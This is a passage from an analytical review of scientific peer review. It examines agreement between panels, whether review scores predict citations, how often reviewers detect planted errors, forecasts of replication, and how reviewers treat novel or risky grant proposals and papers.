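| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| All panel members, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Three panels gave one application average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 before they discussed it, and 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0 afterwards. A fourth panel scored it 3.7 and never discussed it.

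The rules partly explain the rise in agreement within panels. The assigned reviewers announce their final scores, and NIH expects everyone else to stay within that range or say that they are going outside it. The fall in agreement between panels is less certain, because it is based on only 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, and a test of whether the gap between panels had widened gave a p-value of 0.051. It is safer to conclude only that discussion did not bring separate panels closer together.

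The recordings show how reviewers can change their scores together. In one meeting, all three assigned reviewers announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems, another member agreed, and all three reviewers changed their scores to a less favorable 5. The chair may have been right, but a different chair might have let the 4s stand. If the chair was wrong, all three reviewers now shared the same error.

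Discussion also did little to make scores more reliable in real decisions. According to Pier and colleagues, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland, and discussion did not make the scores more reliable. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw their reviews and 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had discussed the papers.

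Discussion may also explain an oddity in the 2014 data. Cortes and Lawrence adjusted about 6,000 scores for each reviewer's usual harshness and found that half of the remaining variation was common to the reviewers of a paper. This implies a correlation of 0.50 between single reviewers and, by the Spearman-Brown formula, 0.75 between the averages of three. Cortes and Lawrence treat 0.50 as the correlation to expect between committees, and they observed 0.55. If reviewers had already moved towards their colleagues' scores, part of the shared variation came from the committee rather than the paper and would not carry over to another committee. Cortes and Lawrence's simulation of the conference, which assumed that it would, gave an overlap of about 62% between the two lists, compared with about 50% in reality.

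The Swiss National Science Foundation tested how much panel meetings change its funding decisions, using 134 applications for postdoctoral fellowships (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021, *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*). In the official procedure, two panel members scored each application. The foundation funded the highest-scoring applications and rejected the lowest-scoring ones, and a panel met to discuss the 67 in between. The simplified procedure replaced the meeting with a score from a third expert. It ranked the applications by average score and funded the same number, drawing lots to break ties at the funding line.

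The simplified and official procedures agreed on 80.6% of applications. Because the foundation funded more than half of them, chance would have given 50%. Bieri and colleagues call the result remarkable, since earlier studies had found agreement of 65 to 83% between independent panels. But those panels had no reviewers in common, while two of the three scores in the simplified procedure came from people who also scored for the official one. On the applications that the panel discussed, the procedures agreed only 64% of the time, and chance would again have given about 50%.

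Without the third expert, the two procedures used identical scores, and agreement rose to 86.6%. The meeting and the drawing of lots accounted for the remaining differences, which affected 18 of 134 applications. Earlier studies cited by Bieri and colleagues also found that discussion changes about one result in ten. Not all of these changes were due to chance. The meetings led to fellowships for 29 women, compared with 25 based on the two scores alone, and the researchers suggest that panel members may have considered the foundation's aim of promoting women.

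### Telling weak work from the rest

A committee that would not pick the same top 20% twice can still judge the weakest papers reliably. With the correlation of 0.61 used above, a paper in one committee's bottom fifth has only about a 2% chance of reaching the other committee's top fifth, compared with 20% if the scores were random.

The Australian data show the same thing, since 61% of proposals stayed below the funding line every time the researchers redrew the scores. In the Swiss comparison, the third expert's score changed the result for only one of the 37 applications the foundation had funded without discussion and one of the 30 it had rejected. At the Volkswagen Foundation, nine of the ten proposals the applicants chose had also survived the staff's first cut, which removed half the pool. Graves and colleagues cite another study, of 248 proposals, in which agreement between two review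 processes had a kappa of 0.29 when they ranked proposals, but 0.44 when they only had to separate the clearly fundable from the rest.

The NeurIPS tables provide less evidence than they seem to that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. In 2021, a second committee would have rejected 85% of the papers the first rejected, but accepted only 49% of those it accepted. Most of that contrast is chance, since committees deciding at random would have matched on 77% of rejections and 23% of acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence also conclude that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers, but they base this on later citations.

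A committee that can accept only a quarter of submissions has to reject many papers that are far from the weakest, even if it is good at recognising weak work. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, one would have accepted 15% of those the other rejected. At that rate, a second committee would have accepted roughly 900 of the 5,847 papers that NeurIPS rejected that year after review by a single committee.

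## Whether reviews predict impact, errors and replication

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so researchers test validity by comparing reviews with evidence the reviewers did not produce. Most have used later citations. Some have planted errors in manuscripts to see whether reviewers would find them, and others have asked experts to forecast which published findings would replicate.

### Grant scores and later output

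The largest test covers 137,215 research project grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) counted each grant's publications within five years, the citations to those publications up to 2013, and the patents that built on them. They compared these counts with the grants' percentile scores, where 0 is best and 100 is worst.

A raw comparison could mislead in several ways. Money helps people publish, so funded applicants would outperform unfunded ones even if NIH had picked them at random. Li and Agha left out unfunded proposals for that reason. Older grants have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others. A panel might also reward well-known applicants, who would write influential papers whatever they proposed. Li and Agha added controls for these other factors one group at a time. The table shows how much lower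 output was when a grant's score was one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points.

| Controls | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −14.6% | −18.6% |
| Panel, year and NIH institute | −8.8% | −19.6% |
| Also the applicant's past publications and citations | −7.4% | −15.2% |
| Also degrees, experience, earlier grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | −7.3% | −14.8% |

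Past publications explained about a fifth of the relationship between panel scores and citations, and the later controls explained almost none of it. The panels apparently learned something from the proposals that was not on applicants' CVs. The relationship was stronger for the most successful work. With all the controls, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer publications in the top 0.1% by citations and 14% fewer patents.

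Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of the grants in an earlier analysis had scores that would no longer be competitive. Because panels now have to rank good proposals against each other, they looked only at the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. Among these, the score explained less than 1% of the variation in citations. If one splits the grants into a more cited half and a less cited half and draws one at random from each, the more cited grant has the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% had produced no citations.

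The two results come from the same data and are compatible. In the reanalysis, each percentile point meant 9.6 fewer citations on average, so grants at the 5th percentile would average 96 more than grants at the 15th. That is a third of the overall mean of 291. But single grants differ by much more than 96 citations, with a standard deviation of 574 in the full data. For a straight-line relationship, ignoring the sign,

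correlation = slope × (standard deviation of scores / standard deviation of citations)

The scores in the reanalysis have a standard deviation of 5.6, which gives a correlation of about 0.09 (9.6 × 5.6 / 574). Squaring this gives just under 1% of the variation, which is what Fang and colleagues found. A gap of 96 citations per grant adds up over the thousands of grants NIH funds, but it is of little use for telling which of two proposals will do better.

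Fang and colleagues go too far when they call most grants between the 3rd and 20th percentiles indistinguishable. Their evidence is that grants at each percentile did not differ significantly from grants one point away. With about 4,900 grants at each point, the difference between two neighbouring averages has a standard error of about 12 citations, so this test would usually miss a true difference of 9.6. Li and Agha found that expected citations fell as scores worsened, all the way to the 50th percentile, and fell most steeply among the very best scores. For publications in the top 0.1%, grants at the 20th and 30th percentiles barely differed.

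Their objection about timing is stronger. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while funding lines became stricter. Later grants therefore tend to have both better scores and more citations, regardless of how well the panels judged them. This may have inflated the 9.6, but it cannot explain Li and Agha's result, because the relationship between scores and citations did not shrink when they compared grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year.

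Fang and colleagues also cite two smaller NIH studies that found no correlation between scores and output. One covered just over 400 grants and would probably have missed a correlation of 0.09. The other covered 1,492 heart and lung grants and would probably have detected a correlation of that size, so the relationship may be weaker in some fields than in others.

### Conference papers after seven years

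Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the NeurIPS 2014 submissions had received seven years later. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate. They had data on all 414 accepted papers and traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones, most of which had appeared at another venue. The 2014 reviewers had scored each paper's quality, marked whether it might have a major impact, and rated their confidence in their own review from 1 to 5.

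| Reviewers' rating | Papers | Correlation with citations | Correlation between the two committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Accepted | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Quality | Rejected | 0.22 | |
| Potential impact | Accepted | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Confidence | Accepted | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The quality score largely decided which papers were accepted, but it had no detectable correlation with citations among those papers and a weak one among the rejected papers. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence base their view that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than strong ones on the difference between the two correlations.

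Range restriction explains part of the difference, because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores. If scores follow a bell curve and matter equally at both ends, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers implies about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The measured correlation of 0.05 (standard error 0.05) is about two standard errors below that, which hints that range restriction isn't the whole explanation. But 0.05 is also compatible with the 0.09 for NIH grants, and 414 papers are too few to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.09 from zero.

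Li and Agha seem to report the opposite about weak work. In their study, review scores were most informative among the best grants and did not help screen out projects whose papers few people cited. But NIH had already turned down most of the weak proposals, so the study could not test whether panels recognise them.

Reviewers' confidence was the best predictor of a NeurIPS paper's citations. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which also find more readers. Reviewers may also be more confident about popular topics, where more people could cite the paper.

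The same table shows that a more reliable score isn't always more valid. The two committees agreed more about quality than about confidence, but confidence was more closely related to citations. The comparison puts the quality score at some disadvantage, because NeurIPS had used it to select the accepted papers, which narrowed its range.

### Papers that top medical journals turned down

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which 757 were published elsewhere, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014). The decisions were sensible on the whole, since papers that editors rejected without review later got fewer citations than those they sent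 to reviewers. Among both accepted and rejected papers, those with better reviews also got more citations.

The three journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review, and this was the finding that drew attention. Siler and colleagues ask whether peer review is badly suited to recognising the most important work.

The figures suggest that the journals were not especially good at spotting the biggest successes, but 14 papers are too few to show that they were biased against such papers. The journals had accepted only about 8% of the 808 papers in the data that were eventually published. A random draw of 14 would include about one accepted paper on average, and none about a third of the time. The editors had also turned down roughly three-quarters of all the rejected manuscripts without review, so about 11 of 14 randomly chosen rejected papers would have been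 turned down that way.

In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014), an executive editor of the *BMJ*, replied that its research editors look for things like breadth of interest and potential impact on clinical practice, and do not try to pick papers that will be cited. She also separates two judgments that people often confuse when they complain about peer review. Specialists have to assess whether a study was done properly, but editors routinely decide for themselves whether it is important enough for their readers. No specialist at the rejecting journal saw 12 of the 14 papers, so those 12 rejections are weak evidence about reviewers.

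### Why citations are a poor yardstick

Acceptance and funding raise the citation and publication counts that researchers use to check whether the decision was right, which makes selection look more accurate than it was. A paper in *The Lancet* picks up extra citations because more people read it there than in a minor journal, and a grant pays for staff who write more papers. In *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal*, for example, accepted papers averaged 8.1 citations in the three years after publication, compared with 5.2 for all submissions. These figures don't show how much of the gap came from the journal's readership rather than the reviewers' judgment.

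One way around this is to compare papers within the same journal. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compares rejected manuscripts with the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. The rejected manuscripts got about 40% as many citations, which suggests that the first journal's decision reflected a real weakness.

*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports a similar result for a journal of social simulation. Papers the journal published averaged 34.4 citations, while those it rejected and another journal later published averaged 13.7. More than half of the rejected manuscripts went to journals with a higher impact factor (the average number of citations per recent paper), so less prominent venues can hardly explain the gap.

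In *The Benefits of Rejection*, Williams reports on a large survey in which papers resubmitted after a rejection got more citations. Authors may have improved these papers before resubmitting them. If so, the cited version differs from the one the first reviewers read.

Reputation can also make panels look more accurate than they are. Credit tends to go to researchers who are already well known, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. If panels favour famous applicants and other researchers prefer to cite famous authors, citations will appear to confirm the panels' judgment. Reviewers and citing authors work in the same field and are likely to share prejudices, so citations can make a shared error look like good judgment. Li and Agha's controls for past output and institution account for some of this, but not for fashions in research topics.

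Citations also miss some kinds of success, and a paper can be cited by people pointing out its mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence mention adoption by industry and use in public policy as successes that citations miss.

### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers who plant errors in a manuscript know what reviewers should find. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers for an emergency medicine journal a manuscript describing a fictitious trial of propranolol for migraine. Of the 203 who reviewed it, 68% missed that the results did not support the conclusions. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted.

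*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), the largest of these trials, involved 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Some attended a workshop, some received a self-teaching package, and a control group got no training. The researchers put nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers, then sent out the first paper before the training and the other two after it. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article that criticises peer review.

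| Trial | Errors planted | Reviewers | Found by the average reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major, 13 minor | 203 | About a third of the major errors |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 221 | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues | 9 major, 5 minor in each paper | 418–522 per paper | 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors |

In all three trials, the average reviewer found between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. Training made little difference. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers caught an average of 2.58 serious errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third.

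Reviewers who found more errors were also more likely to recommend rejection. In the migraine trial, reviewers who recommended acceptance had found 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% for those who recommended rejection. At the *BMJ*, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its randomisation was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. This is most likely because reviewers respond sensibly to the errors they notice, but someone who has already decided to reject a paper may also look harder for reasons.

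These counts may understate what reviewers notice, because a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest. That explanation is less plausible for reviewers who recommended acceptance, since they had evidently found nothing fatal.

Journals normally use more than one reviewer, and an error is caught if any one of them notices it. Suppose a paper contains nine errors and each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Three reviewers would then find 64% of the errors on average, and ten would find 97%. In practice, some errors are much easier to see than others. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of three errors but only a 13% chance of finding each of the other six. The average reviewer still finds 2.58 of the nine errors, or 29%, but three reviewers together find only 54% and ten find 83%. Extra reviewers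 do little to reveal an error that nearly everyone overlooks, so it acts like an error the reviewers share.

Schroter and colleagues say that reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. Reviewers are also poor at noticing missing information. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. According to *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*, reviewers sometimes made things worse by asking for inappropriate changes.

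All of the planted errors were visible in the text, but errors in data or code may not be, and reviewers may be unable to check for them without access to the data. SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to assess the credibility of social and behavioural science, found that data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 published papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

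SCORE researchers repeated the original analysis for 143 papers. They got exactly the published result for 54% of them and at least roughly the same result for 74%. A mismatch does not always mean the paper was wrong. Sometimes the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, and in those cases they matched the result exactly only 11% of the time. But even with both the original data and the code, they could not exactly reproduce about a quarter of the papers.

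### Forecasting which findings replicate

In a replication, researchers study the same question as the original study but collect new data. Several teams have asked researchers to forecast the outcomes of replications, either in a survey or in a prediction market. In a market, participants trade shares that pay out if the finding replicates. If a share that pays one dollar trades at 70 cents, the price implies about a 70% chance that the finding will replicate.

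Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran prediction markets on whether psychology studies would replicate. The markets predicted 29 of 41 outcomes correctly (71%), compared with 58% for a survey of the participants before trading. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from those two journals. Thirteen replicated, and prediction markets correctly predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes.

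*Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* pools four forecasting projects covering 103 findings. Survey and market forecasts both had correlations above 0.5 with the replication outcomes, and the markets did somewhat better. In the more recent *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) are more cautious, saying that markets can predict outcomes to some extent but that running the replication is much more informative.

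As part of SCORE, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, collected forecasts for 3,000 papers. One team used surveys and markets that rewarded accuracy, and the other had small groups discuss each claim in a structured way. The Center for Open Science reports that, by their best measures, the two methods were right 76% and 78% of the time. About half of the findings in SCORE replicated, so guessing the same answer every time would have been right about half the time.

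Mody and colleagues could check these forecasts against only 37 replications, so the 76% success rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Even so, forecasters predicted replication far better than NIH panels predicted citations. Both forecasting methods scored about 76% on the measure that gave 54% for the panels' percentile scores. The tasks differ, however, because a forecaster only has to judge whether a finished study will replicate, whereas a grant panel has to guess what a laboratory will discover over several years.

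Replication is also an imperfect measure. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. By the usual standard, a statistically significant result with the original pattern, they succeeded for 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers. Across all thirteen standards they tried, the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the data and concluded that one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a firm conclusion. A forecaster who knew whether each claim was true would therefore still sometimes disagree with the replication result.

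Forecasters can also share mistaken beliefs. Before the SCORE results came in, Liu, Twardy and colleagues asked participants how replication rates would vary between disciplines, and they expected economics to do best and psychology and education to do worst. This shared expectation may have been wrong, because no field was consistently ahead across SCORE's tests of reproduction, reanalysis and replication, though a field might still do better on replication alone.

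Tyner and colleagues tested published papers, and about half failed to replicate by the usual standard, so publication is weak evidence that a finding is true. Reviewers may still help screen out false findings. The studies that the same journals rejected might have replicated even less often, but nobody repeated them.

The forecasts suggest that experts know more about which findings will hold up than ordinary review reveals. A reviewer may doubt a result and still score the paper well because it would matter if true, whereas a forecaster has to estimate how likely the result is to hold up. Forecasts also pool many people's opinions, while an editor may have only two.

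### What reviewers detect best and worst

Reviewers are best at spotting weaknesses visible in the text, such as unclear writing or an obviously poor design. They can also identify some of the strongest grant proposals, but most good work is hard to rank by its later influence, which depends on what other people do after the review.

Reviewers are less good at checking whether a study is correct, even though this part of the job most clearly calls for a specialist. A typical reviewer misses most of the serious errors in a manuscript, including some that should change the decision. Reviewers who read only the manuscript will miss any error it gives no sign of, such as a mistake in assembling the data.

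## How reviewers treat novel and risky proposals

Many scientists believe that reviewers are prejudiced against unfamiliar ideas. If reviewers share this bias, averaging their scores would not remove it. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, quote former NIH director Raynard Kington as saying that the system probably discourages transformative research. *How should novelty be valued in science?* argues instead that funders and journals prize novelty so highly that incremental work struggles for support. To test either claim, researchers need a measure of novelty that does not depend on how well the work turned out.

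### Measuring novelty and risk

Most studies treat new research as a new combination of existing knowledge. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to grant proposals. A librarian gave each proposal about 12 of the standard terms that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index research, which makes about 66 pairs of terms. A proposal's novelty was the share of its pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers.

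Teplitskiy and colleagues measured how novel and how conventional a paper is from the journals it cites. For each pair of journals in the reference list, they compared how often papers cite both with how often this would happen if citations were shuffled at random. Novelty depends on the paper's most unusual pairs, and conventionality depends on its typical pair. A paper can score high on both if it has a few odd references in an otherwise ordinary list.

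Both methods detect unusual combinations, including ones that make no sense. They can miss a new answer to an old question, because the proposal may use only the usual keywords and references. An idea may also be too new to have a keyword. Journals are a coarser guide than keywords, since a paper that combines research on black holes and bird migration may look conventional if its references on both come from widely cited general journals.

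Funders often ask reviewers to rate a proposal's novelty. A reviewer can recognise a new idea even when it is described in familiar words, but may think an old idea is new because they don't know that somebody has tried it before. Reviewers who dislike a project may mark down its novelty along with everything else.

Novelty is also different from risk. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The idea contradicted decades of medical opinion but was fairly simple to test. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that it caused gastritis. By contrast, the scientists who set out to make insulin with recombinant DNA in the late 1970s relied on established principles but could easily have failed in the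 laboratory.

### Evaluators assigned at random

Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment within a real competition at a US medical school for research ideas on endocrine disease. It drew 150 proposals of about six pages each. The 12 winners received $2,500 each and a better chance at a share of $1 million in later grants. The researchers recruited 142 faculty members, only some of whom had published on the disease, and gave each 15 randomly chosen proposals. The evaluators worked alone, without knowing the applicants' names, and rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10.

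Differences between proposals accounted for 26% of the variation in scores. After correcting for the share expected by chance, a single evaluator's reliability was about 0.2, at the low end of the usual range for grant review.

Evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. Those who had published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points lower on average than those who had not. The researchers also measured how far each proposal was from an evaluator's expertise by comparing its keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. To rule out the effect of some evaluators being habitually harsher than others, they compared scores given by the same evaluator, and found that the most distant proposals scored 0.86 points higher than the closest. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so differences in quality cannot explain this gap.

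Boudreau and colleagues think specialists see more of a proposal's faults. An outsider can understand why a treatment would matter without noticing that the planned test will not work. Scores fell gradually as proposals got closer to the reviewer's own field, whereas specialists trying to hold back competitors would probably have scored the closest proposals sharply lower. Danielle Li found the opposite pattern in real NIH committees, where applicants were more likely to win funding if they cited committee members' work. Those committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals, so personal or professional ties could have influenced them.

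Ranking the proposals by their closest evaluators moved them an average of 31.8 places from their position in the full ranking. Noise would produce much of this shift, which Boudreau and colleagues call "staggering". If scores followed a bell curve and had a reliability of 0.2, ranking each proposal by one randomly chosen evaluator would move it about 34 places on average, and using three evaluators would move it about 24.

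Very novel proposals also received lower scores, but this evidence is weaker because nobody can assign novelty to proposals at random. The researchers adjusted for subject, the applicant's publications and citations, and features such as the proposal's length. They had the necessary data only for applicants from the host university, which left 689 scores. When they fitted a straight line, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points below the least novel, but the actual pattern was curved. Scores rose with novelty at first, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth.

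With 14 evaluators per proposal, the 689 scores cover about 49 proposals, so the most novel fifth may be only about ten. Boudreau and colleagues trust their adjustments because these explain nearly as much of the variation in scores as a separate variable for each proposal would. But with many keywords and so few proposals, the adjustments could fit the scores closely and still leave out something important.

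The size of the penalty is also uncertain. In a 2012 draft by Boudreau and his co-authors, a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. The slope in the published version implies a drop of about 12 points, by a rough conversion.

### Seeing a harsher score

The evaluators in that experiment never learned what others thought. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when evaluators do. In two other competitions for medical research, 369 evaluators scored 97 proposals. Most then saw a made-up range of scores, such as 1 to 3, that supposedly came from other reviewers. After that, the evaluators could change their own score and, in the second competition, explain why.

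The table shows how much they changed their scores, compared with evaluators who saw a range that included their own score.

| Scores compared | After seeing lower scores | After seeing higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| Middle scores only | −0.63 | +0.56 |
| Middle scores, adjusted for the original score | −0.66 | +0.50 |
| Middle scores, comparing each evaluator's own reviews | −0.91 | +0.51 |

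Lane and colleagues conclude that criticism sways evaluators more than praise, but the first row compares different kinds of evaluators. Those who start with a very high score can hardly see a higher one, and those who start with a very low score can hardly see a lower one. Evaluators with middle scores could have seen either, so comparing their reactions is fairer. Without further adjustment, the difference between the two reactions is then only 0.06, well within the margin of error. In the last row it is 0.40, but that is less than two standard errors. Criticism may well carry more weight than praise, but the headline figures probably exaggerate the difference.

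The written explanations give a better idea of why it might. When evaluators saw lower scores, 85% of their comments concerned the proposal itself, such as its design or likely impact, compared with 74% when they saw higher scores and 62% when the ranges matched. Most comments about impact were critical. Evaluators who saw lower scores apparently went back to the proposal to look for faults they had missed.

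Lane and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from reviewing finished papers, where the authors have already set out the strengths and the reviewer's main job is to find problems. The habit works less well for proposals, because a reviewer can point to a missing control group but not to a discovery that nobody has made yet.

In 160 cases, the invented range contained the real average of the other evaluators' scores. Evaluators lowered their own scores in 40 of these cases and raised them in 14. Reranking the proposals with the revised scores replaced four of ten winners in one competition and two of five in the other. The researchers argue that sharing scores therefore favours conservative projects, but they did not measure how risky the projects were. Their conclusion depends on riskier proposals having more visible weaknesses. That is plausible, but a safe proposal can also have an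 obvious weakness, such as adding little to existing knowledge.

### Novel papers at journals

*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) measured the novelty of published papers by whether they cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had. Novel papers tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected. Their citation counts varied more and took longer to accumulate, so they were less likely to be among the most cited papers over a short period. They received more citations from other fields, but not from their own.

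According to the World Economic Forum's *Why we might be overlooking important scientific breakthroughs* (2016), Wang and colleagues recommend counting citations for longer than the usual two or three years. A reviewer who turned down a novel paper can look right on a short count but wrong on one taken ten years later.

These papers may have appeared in lower-impact journals because their authors never submitted them to better ones, rather than because better journals rejected them. Teplitskiy and colleagues addressed this by studying submissions to 49 journals: *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physical science journals from IOP Publishing. Their main analysis covered about 27,000 manuscripts. The journals accepted 32% of these, and the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.6).

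Editors favoured novel papers more than reviewers did. They sent the most novel fifth of papers out for review 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Reviewers' recommendations showed no strong relationship with novelty overall, though reviewers at the physics journals favoured it somewhat. Among papers with equally positive reviews, editors preferred the more novel ones, by 7 percentage points overall and by 18 at *Cell*.

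Familiar material gave papers an even larger advantage, with the most conventional fifth 19.9 points ahead of the least conventional fifth across all the journals. At *Cell*, however, less conventional papers did better. Papers that combined mostly familiar references with a few unusual ones generally did best. Papers that cited a wide range of journals did worse, which may mean that interdisciplinary work faces a separate obstacle.

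These results have one serious weakness. The researchers usually measured novelty from the published version of a paper, so they had to leave out rejected papers they could not trace to another journal. At *Cell*, they could not trace 46% of the rejected submissions. At the physics journals, they could use only 6,785 of 44,350 submissions.

If rejected novel papers are harder to trace than rejected ordinary ones, journals could appear to prefer novelty when they don't. Suppose a journal receives 100 very novel papers and 100 ordinary ones and accepts 20 of each. If researchers can trace 40 of the rejected ordinary papers but only 30 of the rejected novel ones, the acceptance rate will appear to be 33% for ordinary papers and 40% for novel ones, a gap larger than 5.9 points. The researchers checked a group of *Cell* papers using the versions originally submitted, and novelty still predicted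 acceptance. But those papers had all been published, so the check is weak evidence about papers that were never traced. The larger preference at *Cell* is harder to explain this way.

Even if journals accept novel papers more often, they may take longer to process them. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) describes a study by Liang, Mao and Li of about 700,000 publications, in which more novel papers took longer to get through journals.

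### Applicants with novel or risky records

Two European studies of real funding decisions found that novelty was a disadvantage, as the medical school experiment had. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) examined all applications to a Swiss funding programme. Scientists whose earlier work was more novel were more likely to apply, but they got lower ratings and were less likely to win a grant.

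Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, reached a similar conclusion about the European Research Council (ERC), which the European Commission set up in 2007 to support high-risk, high-gain research. Applicants with a history of highly novel papers were less likely to get a grant, even if their past papers had been highly influential. Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim* adds that, according to the study, the panels took shortcuts because they had so many proposals to read.

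The ERC objected, in Science|Business' *Novel ideas bold bets*, that the study inferred a proposal's novelty from the applicant's earlier papers. Those papers may be a poor guide, because a scientist with an unconventional record can propose a routine project. The decisions it examined also date from 2007 to 2013. These are fair objections to using the study to judge today's ERC. They matter less to the question of whether panels favoured people who had done novel work, since panels also judge applicants on their records.

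The ERC study also shows how easily researchers confuse novelty with risk. An earlier version, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, used novelty as a stand-in for risk. The title of the published version refers only to novel research.

Azoulay and Greenblatt measured the two separately, using 103,164 cycles of NIH research grants between 1980 and 2015. When a grant ends, the scientist can compete for a renewal. They used the papers each grant produced to judge how risky the work had been, then compared renewal rates for the riskiest tenth of grants and the least risky tenth.

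| Sign of risk | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|
| Wide gap between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Later papers cite the work but ignore what it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Topics new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
| Topics that similar NIH grants did not cover | 4.0 points lower |

Grants with more novel research, by contrast, were renewed more often. This conflicts with the idea that reviewers are generally prejudiced against novelty, but not necessarily with the medical school result. In deciding on renewals, NIH was judging projects that already had results, much as journal editors judge finished papers.

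The penalty for risk may also have other causes. The public data do not show which scientists applied for renewal and failed, so the analysis would count a grant as not renewed even if its holder had moved to a new topic and chosen to apply for a new grant instead. A wide gap in citations also means that at least one paper attracted very little interest, which a renewal panel may reasonably hold against the project. However, the data include only grants that had already won funding once, and the figures would understate the penalty if panels had rejected the riskiest proposals at that stage.

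Ayoubi and Pezzoni recommend bringing reviewers from other fields onto panels, or drawing lots among eligible proposals. They argue that outsiders can see benefits that specialists overlook, which fits the finding that researchers in other fields are quicker to cite novel papers. But in the medical school experiment, distance from the topic raised scores about equally for novel and conventional proposals, so adding outsiders would have raised scores without helping novel proposals in particular.

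### When reviewers are divided

Funding may also be conservative because bold proposals divide reviewers and funders usually average the scores. Suppose three reviewers each score two proposals from 1 to 10, where 10 is best.

| Scores | Average | Median | Average without the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 4 | 7.33 | 9 | 9 |
| 8, 8, 7 | 7.67 | 8 | 8 |

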